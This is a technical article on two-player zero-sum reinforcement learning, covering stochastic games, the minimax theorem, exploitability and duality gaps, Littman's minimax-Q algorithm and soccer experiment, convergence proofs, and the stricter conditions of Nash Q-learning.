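# Nash Q-learning and centralised critics in two-player zero-sum reinforcement learning

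## Zero-sum stochastic games and how a policy is judged

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The classical theory assumes one learner in an environment with fixed rules. Two-player zero-sum reinforcement learning adds a second learner with the opposite goal, so that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

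Littman proposed the minimax-Q algorithm for this setting in 1994, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and Hu and Wellman followed with Nash Q-learning in 1998. Both algorithms estimate how good each pair of actions is, one action from each player, and use game theory to turn those estimates into a way of playing. Later systems store the estimates in a neural network, which researchers often call a centralised critic. Comparing such methods requires a model of the game and a standard for good play, both of which come from game theory.

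### The game model

The model is the stochastic game, also called the Markov game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

The two-player zero-sum version has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ for the maximising player, and a finite set of actions $B$ for the minimising player. In state $s$ the players simultaneously choose actions $a$ and $b$, which form the joint action $(a,b)$. The maximiser then receives the reward $r(s,a,b)$, the minimiser receives $-r(s,a,b)$, and the game moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

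A policy gives, for each state, a probability distribution over the player's own actions. With $\mu$ for the maximiser's policy and $\nu$ for the minimiser's, the expected discounted reward from state $s$ is

$$V^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Littman points out that one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. This is close to Shapley's formulation. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley studied games that have some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do. Without discounting, some games have no optimal policy, because it can be advantageous to postpone a risky action forever.

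A zero-sum stochastic game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, if the opponent has only one action. If there is only one state and each player acts once, it reduces to a matrix game, a table of payoffs with a row for each of the maximiser's actions and a column for each of the minimiser's.

### Matrix games and the need to randomise

Rock, paper, scissors is a matrix game with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A player who always shows the same gesture loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who chooses each gesture with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent. Such a probability distribution over actions is called a mixed strategy.

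The need to randomise distinguishes these games from single-agent learning, where some deterministic policy is always optimal, and from games with alternating turns. In backgammon, as Littman notes, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best random one. Players need to randomise here because they move simultaneously, so neither knows what the other is about to do, and each must avoid being predictable.

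John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 makes "as well as possible" precise. Let $M$ be the payoff matrix, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} M y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} M y \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the maximiser commits to a mixed strategy first and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right, the minimiser commits first. The two numbers are equal, so going first is no disadvantage as long as the player reveals only the probabilities and not the action drawn. The common number $v$ is the value of the game.

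A small example shows the theorem at work. The entries are the maximiser's payoffs.

| | Minimiser's first action | Minimiser's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser's first action** | 2 | −1 |
| **Maximiser's second action** | −1 | 1 |

If the players choose deterministically in this game, the payoff depends on who commits first. A maximiser who commits to either row is guaranteed only −1, while a minimiser who commits to a column can at best hold the maximiser to 1. Suppose instead that the maximiser plays the first row with probability $x$. The expected payoff is $2x - (1-x) = 3x - 1$ against the first column and $-x + (1-x) = 1 - 2x$ against the second. The first rises with $x$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Solving $3x - 1 = 1 - 2x$ gives $x = 2/5$, where both payoffs equal $1/5$, the value of the game. The same calculation for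 the minimiser gives probability $2/5$ on the first column and the same value.

The maximiser plays the first row less than half the time, even though that row contains the largest payoff in the table, 2. If the maximiser played it more often, the opponent would switch to the second column.

*MMAT5360 Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, derives a formula for the value of a two-by-two game. If the matrix has rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the value is $(ad-bc)/(a-b-c+d)$. The formula holds only if the matrix has no saddle point, meaning an entry that is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. If there is a saddle point, each player can play the action that leads to it.

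Larger matrix games call for linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program looks for the largest $v$ that some mixed strategy can guarantee:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(a)\,M(a,b) \ge v \;\text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_a x(a) = 1, \qquad x(a) \ge 0.$$

Each action of the opponent contributes one constraint in the linear program. In rock, paper, scissors, the constraint for the opponent's rock requires the probability of paper minus the probability of scissors to be at least $v$. The solution is $v = 0$, with probability one third on each gesture. Lecture notes from Brown University also use linear programming to prove the minimax theorem, and present this proof as preferable to von Neumann's because it constructs the optimal strategies.

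### Shapley's theorem

In a stochastic game with many states, a player could condition every move on the whole history of play. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) points out that the space of such strategies is infinite-dimensional, so the existence theorem for finite games does not apply. The matrix argument still fails if each player is restricted to one mixed strategy per state, because $V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is in general not bilinear in the two policies, unlike $x^{\top} M y$ in a matrix game (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*, Princeton dissertation).

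Shapley proved in 1953 that every finite discounted zero-sum stochastic game has a value $V^*(s)$ at each state, and that both players have optimal policies that are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state, not on the time or the history. A learning algorithm can therefore look for one mixed strategy per state without ruling out an optimal policy.

The structure behind the theorem reappears in nearly every method for these games. Let $Q^*(s,a,b)$ be the expected discounted reward when the players take the joint action $(a,b)$ in state $s$ and both play optimally from then on. This is the joint-action Q-function under optimal play, and it satisfies

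$$Q^*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \operatorname{val}\big(Q^*(s,\cdot,\cdot)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{val}$ is the value of a matrix game. At each state the Q-values of the joint actions form a payoff matrix, the stage game, and an optimal policy at that state is a solution of that matrix. Shapley's proof turns the two equations into a repeated update that converges from any starting values.

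Suppose, for example, that the game has a single state with the two-by-two reward matrix above, and that the players repeat it forever with $\gamma = 0.9$. The value must satisfy $V^* = 0.2 + 0.9\,V^*$, so $V^* = 2$. The stage game adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to every entry, giving rows $(3.8,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.8,\ 2.8)$. Its value is again 2, and the optimal strategy still puts 2/5 on the first row. With several states, the added amount depends on the joint action, so future rewards can change the optimal strategy.

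### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. Write $V^{\mu,\dagger}(s) = \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ for what the maximiser gets when $\mu$ meets its best response, and $V^{\dagger,\nu}(s) = \max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ for what the minimiser concedes when $\nu$ meets its own. A pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

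$$V^{\mu,\nu^*}(s) \;\le\; V^{\mu^*,\nu^*}(s) \;\le\; V^{\mu^*,\nu}(s) \quad \text{for all } \mu, \nu \text{ and } s.$$

A zero-sum game has a unique value, but it can have more than one Nash equilibrium. In a matrix game whose payoffs are all zero, for example, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) is therefore incorrect in stating that zero-sum games have a unique Nash equilibrium. Having several equilibria causes little difficulty in zero-sum games, because any optimal policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy of the other, so the players need not agree on which equilibrium to play.

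Policies that come out of training are rarely exact equilibria, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. Following Ding, the exploitability of a policy is its shortfall from the game's value against a best response, measured from a starting state $s_1$:

$$\operatorname{expl}(\mu) = V^*(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1), \qquad \operatorname{expl}(\nu) = V^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V^*(s_1).$$

The sum of the two is the duality gap,

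$$\operatorname{Gap}(\mu,\nu) = V^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1).$$

The gap is never negative, and in a matrix game it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes it as the players' combined loss from not playing best responses. The game's value cancels out of the sum, so an experimenter can compute the gap by computing two best responses, without solving the game.

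*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses "NashConv" for the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, while *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) calls each player's possible gain "exploitability". Both papers measure gains from the payoff of the policy pair being played, whereas Ding measures from the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, both baselines give the same total, but the amounts for each player can differ.

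The two-by-two game shows the difference when both players choose each action half the time. The maximiser's policy guarantees only 0, because the opponent can always play the second column, so its exploitability is 1/5. The minimiser's policy concedes 1/2 to an opponent who always plays the first row, so its exploitability is 3/10, and the duality gap is 1/2. Played against each other, the two policies give the maximiser 1/4. Each player could gain 1/4 by deviating, and these gains also sum to 1/2.

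The maximiser in this example earns 1/4 against its opponent, more than the value of the game, but its policy is still exploitable. The result against any one opponent $\nu$ is only an upper bound on $V^{\mu,\dagger}$, the result against the worst-case opponent. A score below the game's value therefore proves that a policy is exploitable, but a high score does not show whether it is.

In Littman's experiments, two players compete for a ball on a four-by-five grid, move simultaneously, and score by carrying the ball into a goal. Littman trained one policy for a million steps with ordinary Q-learning against another Q-learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its completed games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-built one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of the 1,200 games that finished. Its defence was, "by luck",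 perfect against the hand-built player, but its attack was deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The losses to the challenger show that the policy was highly exploitable, and this kind of test can only underestimate exploitability, because a trained challenger may fall short of a best response.

Weaker evidence than Littman's remains common. Ding observes that, outside poker, many well-known multi-agent systems were evaluated against fixed agents, average human players, or experts over a few games. Ding considers it "highly unclear" whether their policies would hold up against an opponent trying to exploit them.

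### What goes wrong with ordinary Q-learning

Q-learning is the single-agent algorithm from which the two-player methods descend. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves that number a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

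$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big).$$

In a finite environment with fixed rules and bounded rewards, these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability one, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. They still converge against a fixed opponent, because the opponent's policy is then part of the environment, and Q-learning finds a best response to it.

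An opponent that also learns keeps changing the values the learner is trying to estimate, because the reward and next state that follow the learner's action $a$ depend on the opponent's policy. In the two-by-two game, if the opponent plays the first column with probability $y$, the learner's first action has expected reward $3y - 1$ and the second has $1 - 2y$. As $y$ rises from 0 to 1, the first action's expected reward rises from −1 to 2, and it becomes the better action once $y$ exceeds $2/5$. Littman adds that two Q-learners trained together are prone to "locking up", where both stop learning too early.

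A second difficulty would remain even if the opponent's policy were fixed. At the equilibrium, both of the learner's actions are worth exactly 1/5, so their values do not determine the right mixture, which is 2/5 and 3/5. Taking the maximum picks one action, which gives a deterministic and exploitable policy.

A joint-action Q-function $Q(s,a,b)$ stores all four entries of the table, so one can recompute the mixture from them. The immediate reward for a given joint action no longer depends on how often the opponent plays $b$, but the value of the next state still depends on an assumption about later play.

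### Critics, policy networks and the last iterate

Tables of Q-values become too large to use in most games of interest, so later methods approximate them with neural networks. A critic is a learned value function used to derive or train a policy. A centralised critic takes both players' observations and actions as input during training. Some methods get the policy by solving the critic's stage game. Others train a separate policy network, or actor, which chooses one player's actions, usually from that player's own observation.

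Convergence claims for such methods concern either the last iterate, which is the policy a player holds when training ends, or the average, which is a mixture of all the policies it held during training. The two can differ greatly, as they do in fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Ozdaglar and colleagues recount Robinson's 1951 proof that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum matrix game. In rock, paper, scissors they approach one third each, but at each step the player chooses a single gesture and would lose every time to an opponent who knew which one. A guarantee about the average is therefore of little use to someone who intends to deploy the final policy. The average is also awkward to keep with neural networks. Neural fictitious self-play,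 in Ding's account, maintains an additional network to imitate the agent's own past behaviour.

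## Minimax-Q: updating with the value of a matrix game

Minimax-Q, Littman's 1994 algorithm, changes Q-learning in two ways. It stores a Q-value for every joint action in each state, rather than only for each of the learner's own actions. Its update also uses the value of the next state's stage game instead of the largest Q-value at that state.

### The algorithm line by line

The learner keeps tables for the joint-action Q-function $Q(s,a,b)$ and, for each state, a value $V(s)$ and a mixed strategy $\pi(s,\cdot)$. Littman initialises every entry of $Q$ and $V$ to 1, every strategy to uniform, and the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1.

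1. In state $s$, the learner picks an action uniformly at random with a small fixed probability, and otherwise draws one from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
2. Both players act. The learner observes the opponent's action $b$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It forms the target $r + \gamma V(s')$.
4. It moves a single entry towards the target: $Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$.
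5. It solves the linear program for the stage game at $s$ and stores the maximising strategy as $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
6. It stores what that strategy guarantees, $V(s) = \min_{b} \sum_{a} \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a,b)$.
7. It multiplies $\alpha$ by a constant slightly below 1.

Each move changes only one matrix, so the learner solves only one linear program per move. It recomputes $V(s)$ whenever the matrix at $s$ changes, so the $V(s')$ in the target is always the value of the current stage game at $s'$.

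The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities or the reward function, but it must observe the opponent's actions and know the opponent's action set and that the game is zero-sum. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) lists minimax-Q's requirements as including observed actions, knowledge of the game's structure, and solving a matrix game at every step. Littman already called the linear program in the inner loop "somewhat problematic", and suggested that approximate or iterative solutions might be enough, since the program at a given state changes slowly. Games with alternating turns do not require a linear program, because the learner can take a maximum and a minimum over single actions.

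As an example, take the two-by-two rewards from the previous section, with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and set $\gamma = 0.5$. The top-left joint action now ends the game, and the other three return the players to the same state. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, so the learner can keep $\alpha = 1$ and overwrite each entry with its target. Suppose the players take each of the four joint actions once.

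| Joint action (row, column) | Target | Stage game afterwards | $V$ | Probability of first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | any |
| (1, 2) | −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | (2, −0.5), (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | (2, −0.5), (−0.5, 1) | 0.438 | 0.375 |
| (2, 2) | 1 + 0.5 × 0.438 = 1.219 | (2, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.219) | 0.519 | 0.407 |

After the second move, the stored strategy never plays the first row, because the untested entries in the second row still hold the optimistic starting value of 1. Only the random exploration in step 1 could make the learner play the first row again. The final estimate of 0.519 is also above the true value of about 0.343, again because of the starting values.

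### Value iteration and the contraction proof

To see why the updates should settle on the right numbers, it helps to remove the sampling first. Suppose the rewards and transition probabilities are known, and update every state at once:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big(r(s,\cdot,\cdot) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\cdot,\cdot)\,V_k(s')\Big).$$

This is Shapley's value iteration. Shapley's theorem has a short proof, which Farina (2024) describes in the MIT lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games* as showing that an update of this kind is a contraction.

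Begin with a single matrix game. Let $M$ and $N$ be two payoff matrices of the same size, with no entry differing by more than $\delta$, and let $x$ be an optimal strategy for the maximiser in $M$. Against every column of $M$, $x$ earns at least $\operatorname{val}(M)$. Against every column of $N$ it earns at least $\operatorname{val}(M) - \delta$, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of entries and no entry has dropped by more than $\delta$. The best strategy for $N$ does at least as well as $x$, so $\operatorname{val}(N) \ge \operatorname{val}(M) - \delta$. Swapping the two matrices gives the other direction, and therefore

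$$|\operatorname{val}(M) - \operatorname{val}(N)| \le \max_{a,b} |M(a,b) - N(a,b)|.$$

Suppose two estimates $V$ and $W$ of the state values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at any state. The stage games built from them have the same rewards, and their expected next-state values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, since each is an average over next states. Discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma\varepsilon$, so corresponding entries of the two games differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The games' values also differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, by the inequality above. One round of the update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$.

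A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point $V^*$, and repeated updates approach it from any starting values. After $k$ rounds, the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value.

It remains to show that the fixed point $V^*$ is the value of the whole game. Suppose the maximiser plays an optimal strategy of the stage game at every state. Then, whatever the opponent does, one reward plus a final payoff of $V^*(s')$, discounted by $\gamma$, is worth at least $V^*(s)$ in expectation. Applying this $k$ times shows that $k$ discounted rewards plus a final payoff, discounted by $\gamma^k$, are also worth at least $V^*(s)$. The discounted final payoff tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the rewards alone are worth at least $V^*(s)$. By the same argument, the minimiser can keep their value to at most $V^*(s)$.

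The inequality for matrix games depends on the zero-sum assumption. In games that are not zero-sum, a small change in the payoff matrices can cause a large change in the equilibrium payoffs, which is why Nash Q-learning needs much stricter conditions.

### Value iteration on the small game

In the game from the table above, a current estimate $V$ gives a stage game with rows $(2,\ -1 + V/2)$ and $(-1 + V/2,\ 1 + V/2)$. It has no saddle point for the values of $V$ that arise here, so the two-by-two formula applies:

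$$V_{k+1} = \frac{1 + 2V_k - V_k^2/4}{5 - V_k/2}.$$

The estimates start at 0 and rise to 0.200, 0.284, 0.318 and 0.333. Their fixed point satisfies $V^2 - 12V + 4 = 0$, which has roots $6 \pm 4\sqrt{2}$. The larger root, about 11.7, is far above any return possible in the game, so the value is $6 - 4\sqrt{2} \approx 0.343$. The maximiser's probability of playing the first row rises from 0.4 in the first round to $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$ in the limit.

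The error shrinks by a factor of about 0.41 per round, somewhat faster than the guaranteed 0.5. The top-left entry is 2 regardless of the estimate of $V$, so errors in $V$ affect only the other three entries.

The rewards, probabilities and discount factor in this game are all rational, but its value is irrational. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal value, so although linear programming can solve each stage game, no single linear program with rational coefficients has the value of this stochastic game as its optimum. In 2024 Farina described exact computation of equilibria in such games as an open problem in general, even for two players with opposed goals. Approximation is tractable if $\gamma$ is not close to 1. By the contraction bound, cutting the error to a tenth takes 22 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 230 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

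### What sampling adds

Minimax-Q cannot run value iteration directly because the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown. Its targets are noisy because each one uses a single sampled next state, and most of the table is out of date at any moment because the algorithm updates one entry at a time. There was no proof that the algorithm converged when Littman published it, though he wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) that "it sure seemed like it should".

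The first proof came from Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, and a journal version followed from Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their theorem covers a family of algorithms that includes ordinary Q-learning and minimax-Q. Besides $\gamma < 1$ and rewards of finite variance, it has a condition on the step sizes. Let $\alpha_n$ be the learning rate the $n$-th time a given joint action occurs in a given state. With probability one, each such sequence must satisfy

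$$\sum_{n} \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n} \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

Because the first sum is infinite, the starting values eventually lose all their weight. If $\alpha_n$ instead halves at each visit, beginning with 1/2, the initial guess permanently keeps about 29% of the weight. Because the second sum is finite, the noise dies out, which would not happen with a constant learning rate of 0.1. Setting $\alpha_n = 1/n$, which gives a plain average of the targets seen so far, satisfies both conditions. Since no learning rate exceeds 1, the first sum can be infinite only if the players try every joint action in every state infinitely often.

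The last condition is that the operation summarising the next state must not magnify differences between estimates. The inequality in the previous proof shows that the value of a matrix game meets this condition. The maximum and the mean also meet it, but Littman and Szepesvári point out that Boltzmann-weighted averages, which weight each action by an exponential of its Q-value, do not.

The argument is roughly this. Suppose every entry is within $D$ of its true value. Each target is then within $\gamma D$ of the truth on average. With enough visits, the noise averages out and the old estimates fade, so every entry ends up within slightly more than $\gamma D$ of its true value. The argument then repeats from this smaller bound. With $\gamma = 1$ the bound would not shrink, and Littman and Szepesvári warn that updating entries one at a time might then lead to the wrong values.

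Accurate Q-values also give a good policy. If every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, the stored strategy loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per move compared with optimal play, so its exploitability is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound applies to the last iterate. The factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ can be large, and is 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts the geometric convergence of dynamic programming methods, such as value iteration, with the slower, sublinear guarantees for learning from samples. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) describes the finite-time analysis of minimax-Q as largely unexplored, although bounds exist for some variants and for other tabular learners.

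### When the opponent withholds part of the game

The proof allows the opponent to play in any way as long as every joint action keeps occurring, but a real opponent has no reason to ensure this. In the small game, suppose the minimiser always plays the first column during training. The second column then keeps its starting value of 1 in both rows, and the learner's stage game settles at rows $(2, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. Its apparent value is 1, and the linear program returns a strategy that plays the first row at least 60% of the time. If the opponent later switches permanently to the second column, that strategy earns between −2 and −0.4, whereas an optimal strategy guarantees 0.343.

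Littman discusses this weakness in the retrospective. An uncooperative opponent can confine minimax-Q to a small part of the state space during training, after which it may play "extremely poorly" in the test. Littman prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game from experience. R-Max treats any state it has not visited often enough as if it gave the largest possible reward, which leads the learner to explore it. R-Max plays near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, counted over the learner's entire run rather than in a separate test after training.

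### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on the simplified grid soccer game from the previous section. Each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. A defender can therefore block an attacker by standing where the attacker wants to go. A goal is worth one point. After each goal, the players return to their starting positions and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

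The Q-learning policy from the previous section was one of four. Two came from minimax-Q and two from ordinary Q-learning. In each pair, one learner trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same design. All four learners explored at random on 20% of moves, and the learning rate fell from 1 to 0.01 over the million steps.

Each policy then played 100,000 steps against the random player, the hand-built player and its own Q-learning challenger. Every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate discounting. The percentages below are shares of the games that ended in a goal, with the number of such games in brackets.

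| Policy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0% (5,500) |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0% (1,200) |

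The last column comes closest to measuring exploitability. Neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against its challenger, whereas the minimax-Q policies won more than a third of the decided games.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast between minimax-Q and Q-learning in one case. Over 100,000 steps against their challengers, the minimax-Q policies conceded about 1,290 and 1,100 more goals than they scored. The deficit was 5,500 for the Q-learning policy trained against a random player, but only 1,200 for the one trained against another Q-learner, which defended well although its attack was useless. Goal difference is closer to what the players were trying to maximise than the share of decided games won, and by that measure self-play with ordinary Q-learning did about as well as minimax-Q. The experiment is clear evidence that minimax-Q can keep scoring against an opponent trained to beat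 it, but weaker evidence that it was less exploitable overall.

Both minimax-Q policies also fell short of optimal play. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero and an optimal policy should at least break even against any challenger. The better of the two lost to its challenger by 62.5% to 37.5%. Littman described it as beatable "but only barely so", which understates the gap.

Littman's explanation is that training had not converged, and the second column of the table supports it. At convergence the training opponent should make no difference, but the two minimax-Q policies, trained against different opponents, scored 48.1% and 53.7% against the same hand-built player. Before convergence, a strong training opponent helps because it leads play into the states that matter.

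The size of the problem makes this plausible. Two players on different squares, one of them with the ball, can be in $20 \times 19 \times 2 = 760$ states. Each state has 25 joint actions, so the Q-table has 19,000 entries. A million steps therefore allow about 53 updates per entry on average, and far fewer in rarely visited states. By the bound above, errors in those entries can cause a loss of up to 20 times their size.

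Training longer on the same schedule would not have made the convergence theorem apply either. The theorem requires each entry's learning rates to have an infinite sum, but Littman multiplied the rate by about 0.9999954 at every step, so the rates across all entries would sum to only about 217,000 however long the run. The minimax-Q update itself meets the conditions of the proof.

Littman later called the experiments "small scale". The retrospective also attributes to Uther the complaint that play on a rectangular grid ends up in the middle of the field. Uther proposed hexagons instead.

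### Should a learner exploit a weak opponent?

Even a fully converged minimax-Q learner does not exploit its opponent's mistakes. If the opponent in the small game always plays the first column, the first row earns 2, but the optimal mixed strategy earns only 0.343, the same as against a perfect opponent. The soccer results show a similar effect. The Q-learner trained against the random player beat it about 11,200 times in 100,000 steps, compared with about 6,500 for the minimax-Q policy trained against the same player.

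Bowling and Veloso turned this objection into a criterion, which they called rationality. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) states that rationality requires the learner's policy to converge to a best response whenever the opponent's policy converges to a stationary one. Ordinary Q-learning meets this criterion but need not reach an equilibrium when both players learn. Minimax-Q converges to an equilibrium policy but does not meet the criterion.

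Minimax-Q was designed for the worst-case opponent. Littman's 1994 paper warned that a learner that keeps adapting is open to "a devious form of trickery", where the opponent first teaches it a poor policy and then exploits it. Rationality does not prevent this, because it applies only when the opponent eventually settles on a fixed policy.

Critics of the soccer experiment also questioned freezing the policy, since a learner that notices it has become predictable can correct itself and so may not need a mixed strategy. In the retrospective, Littman agrees that the split between training and testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want learning to produce a good fixed policy, as is standard in supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning. The strength of the objection depends on how the policy will be used. The worst case is the right standard for a released policy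 that strangers will study, but in repeated play against one weak opponent, minimax-Q earns much less reward than it could.

The two aims are partly compatible. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) combines fictitious play with Q-learning, and each player updates its Q-values more slowly than its beliefs about the opponent. If play visits every state infinitely often, the beliefs converge to a Nash equilibrium, and each player does as well as possible against an opponent whose strategy settles down. But the current action may remain predictable, as in ordinary fictitious play.

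In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) prove that a wider family of learning rules is rational and convergent, even when the two players use different rules and only one sees the other's actions. Their proof for stochastic games requires a sufficiently small discount factor, a restriction that minimax-Q does not have.

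## Nash Q-learning and why its convergence conditions are strict

Minimax-Q works only when one player's gain is the other's loss. Four years after Littman published it, Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to general-sum games, in which each player has its own reward function and the players' interests may partly coincide. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gives a longer account, with a revised theorem and experiments.

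Nash Q-learning is therefore more general than minimax-Q, but its convergence guarantee is much weaker. The reasons show which property of zero-sum games the minimax-Q proof depends on.

### One table for each player

In a general-sum game, a Nash Q-learner has to observe both players' actions and both rewards, because it cannot infer the other player's reward from its own as it could in a zero-sum game. It keeps two joint-action Q-functions, $Q^1$ for itself and $Q^2$ for the other player, which give the two payoff matrices of the stage game at each state.

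Suppose the players take the joint action $(a,b)$ in state $s$, receive rewards $r^1$ and $r^2$, and arrive in state $s'$. Each learner then does the following.

1. It takes the two matrices $Q^1(s',\cdot,\cdot)$ and $Q^2(s',\cdot,\cdot)$ from its tables.
2. It finds a Nash equilibrium $(x,y)$ of the game they define.
3. It computes each player's expected payoff at that equilibrium, $\operatorname{Nash}^i(s') = x^{\top} Q^i(s')\, y$.
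4. It updates both tables: $Q^i(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^i(s,a,b) + \alpha\,\big(r^i + \gamma \operatorname{Nash}^i(s')\big)$ for $i = 1, 2$.

Nash Q-learning differs from minimax-Q only in how the learner values the next state. Minimax-Q uses what the learner can guarantee against any opponent, while Nash Q-learning uses what the learner would get if both players followed a particular equilibrium.

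The linear program from minimax-Q does not work for step 2 because it requires the opponent's payoffs to be the negative of the learner's. Hu and Wellman used the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player matrix games. It moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron, much as the simplex method does, until it reaches an equilibrium. It always finds one, but the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The game may also have other equilibria with different payoffs.

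Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020) point out in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* that two learners who start with the same tables and see the same actions and rewards will always hold the same estimates. They may still choose different equilibria. In 1998, Hu and Wellman described their algorithm as useful when the game has a unique equilibrium, and said that games with several would require additional learning techniques.

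### Global optima and saddle points

The convergence theorem has the same requirements for exploration and learning rates as the one for minimax-Q. It also requires that the stage games the learner encounters during training either all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point, and that the learner use that equilibrium in its updates.

A global optimum is a joint strategy that gives each player its highest possible payoff in the stage game. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium at which each player does no worse if the other deviates. In the earlier discussion of two-by-two games, saddle points were single matrix entries, but here they can also be pairs of mixed strategies.

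Either condition is enough because it makes a player's equilibrium payoff depend only on that player's own matrix. At a global optimum, the payoff is the largest entry in that matrix. At a saddle point $(x,y)$, player 1 cannot gain by leaving $x$, and player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff by leaving $y$. So $(x,y)$ is also an equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which player 2 aims to minimise player 1's payoff, and player 1 earns the value of that game.

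If no entry of a matrix changes by more than $\delta$, then neither its largest entry nor its value changes by more than $\delta$. The bound on the value is the inequality behind Shapley's contraction proof. The update is therefore a contraction if every stage game has a global optimum, or if every stage game has a saddle point. But a matrix's largest entry can be far above its value, so an estimate that switches between the two can change by much more than $\delta$.

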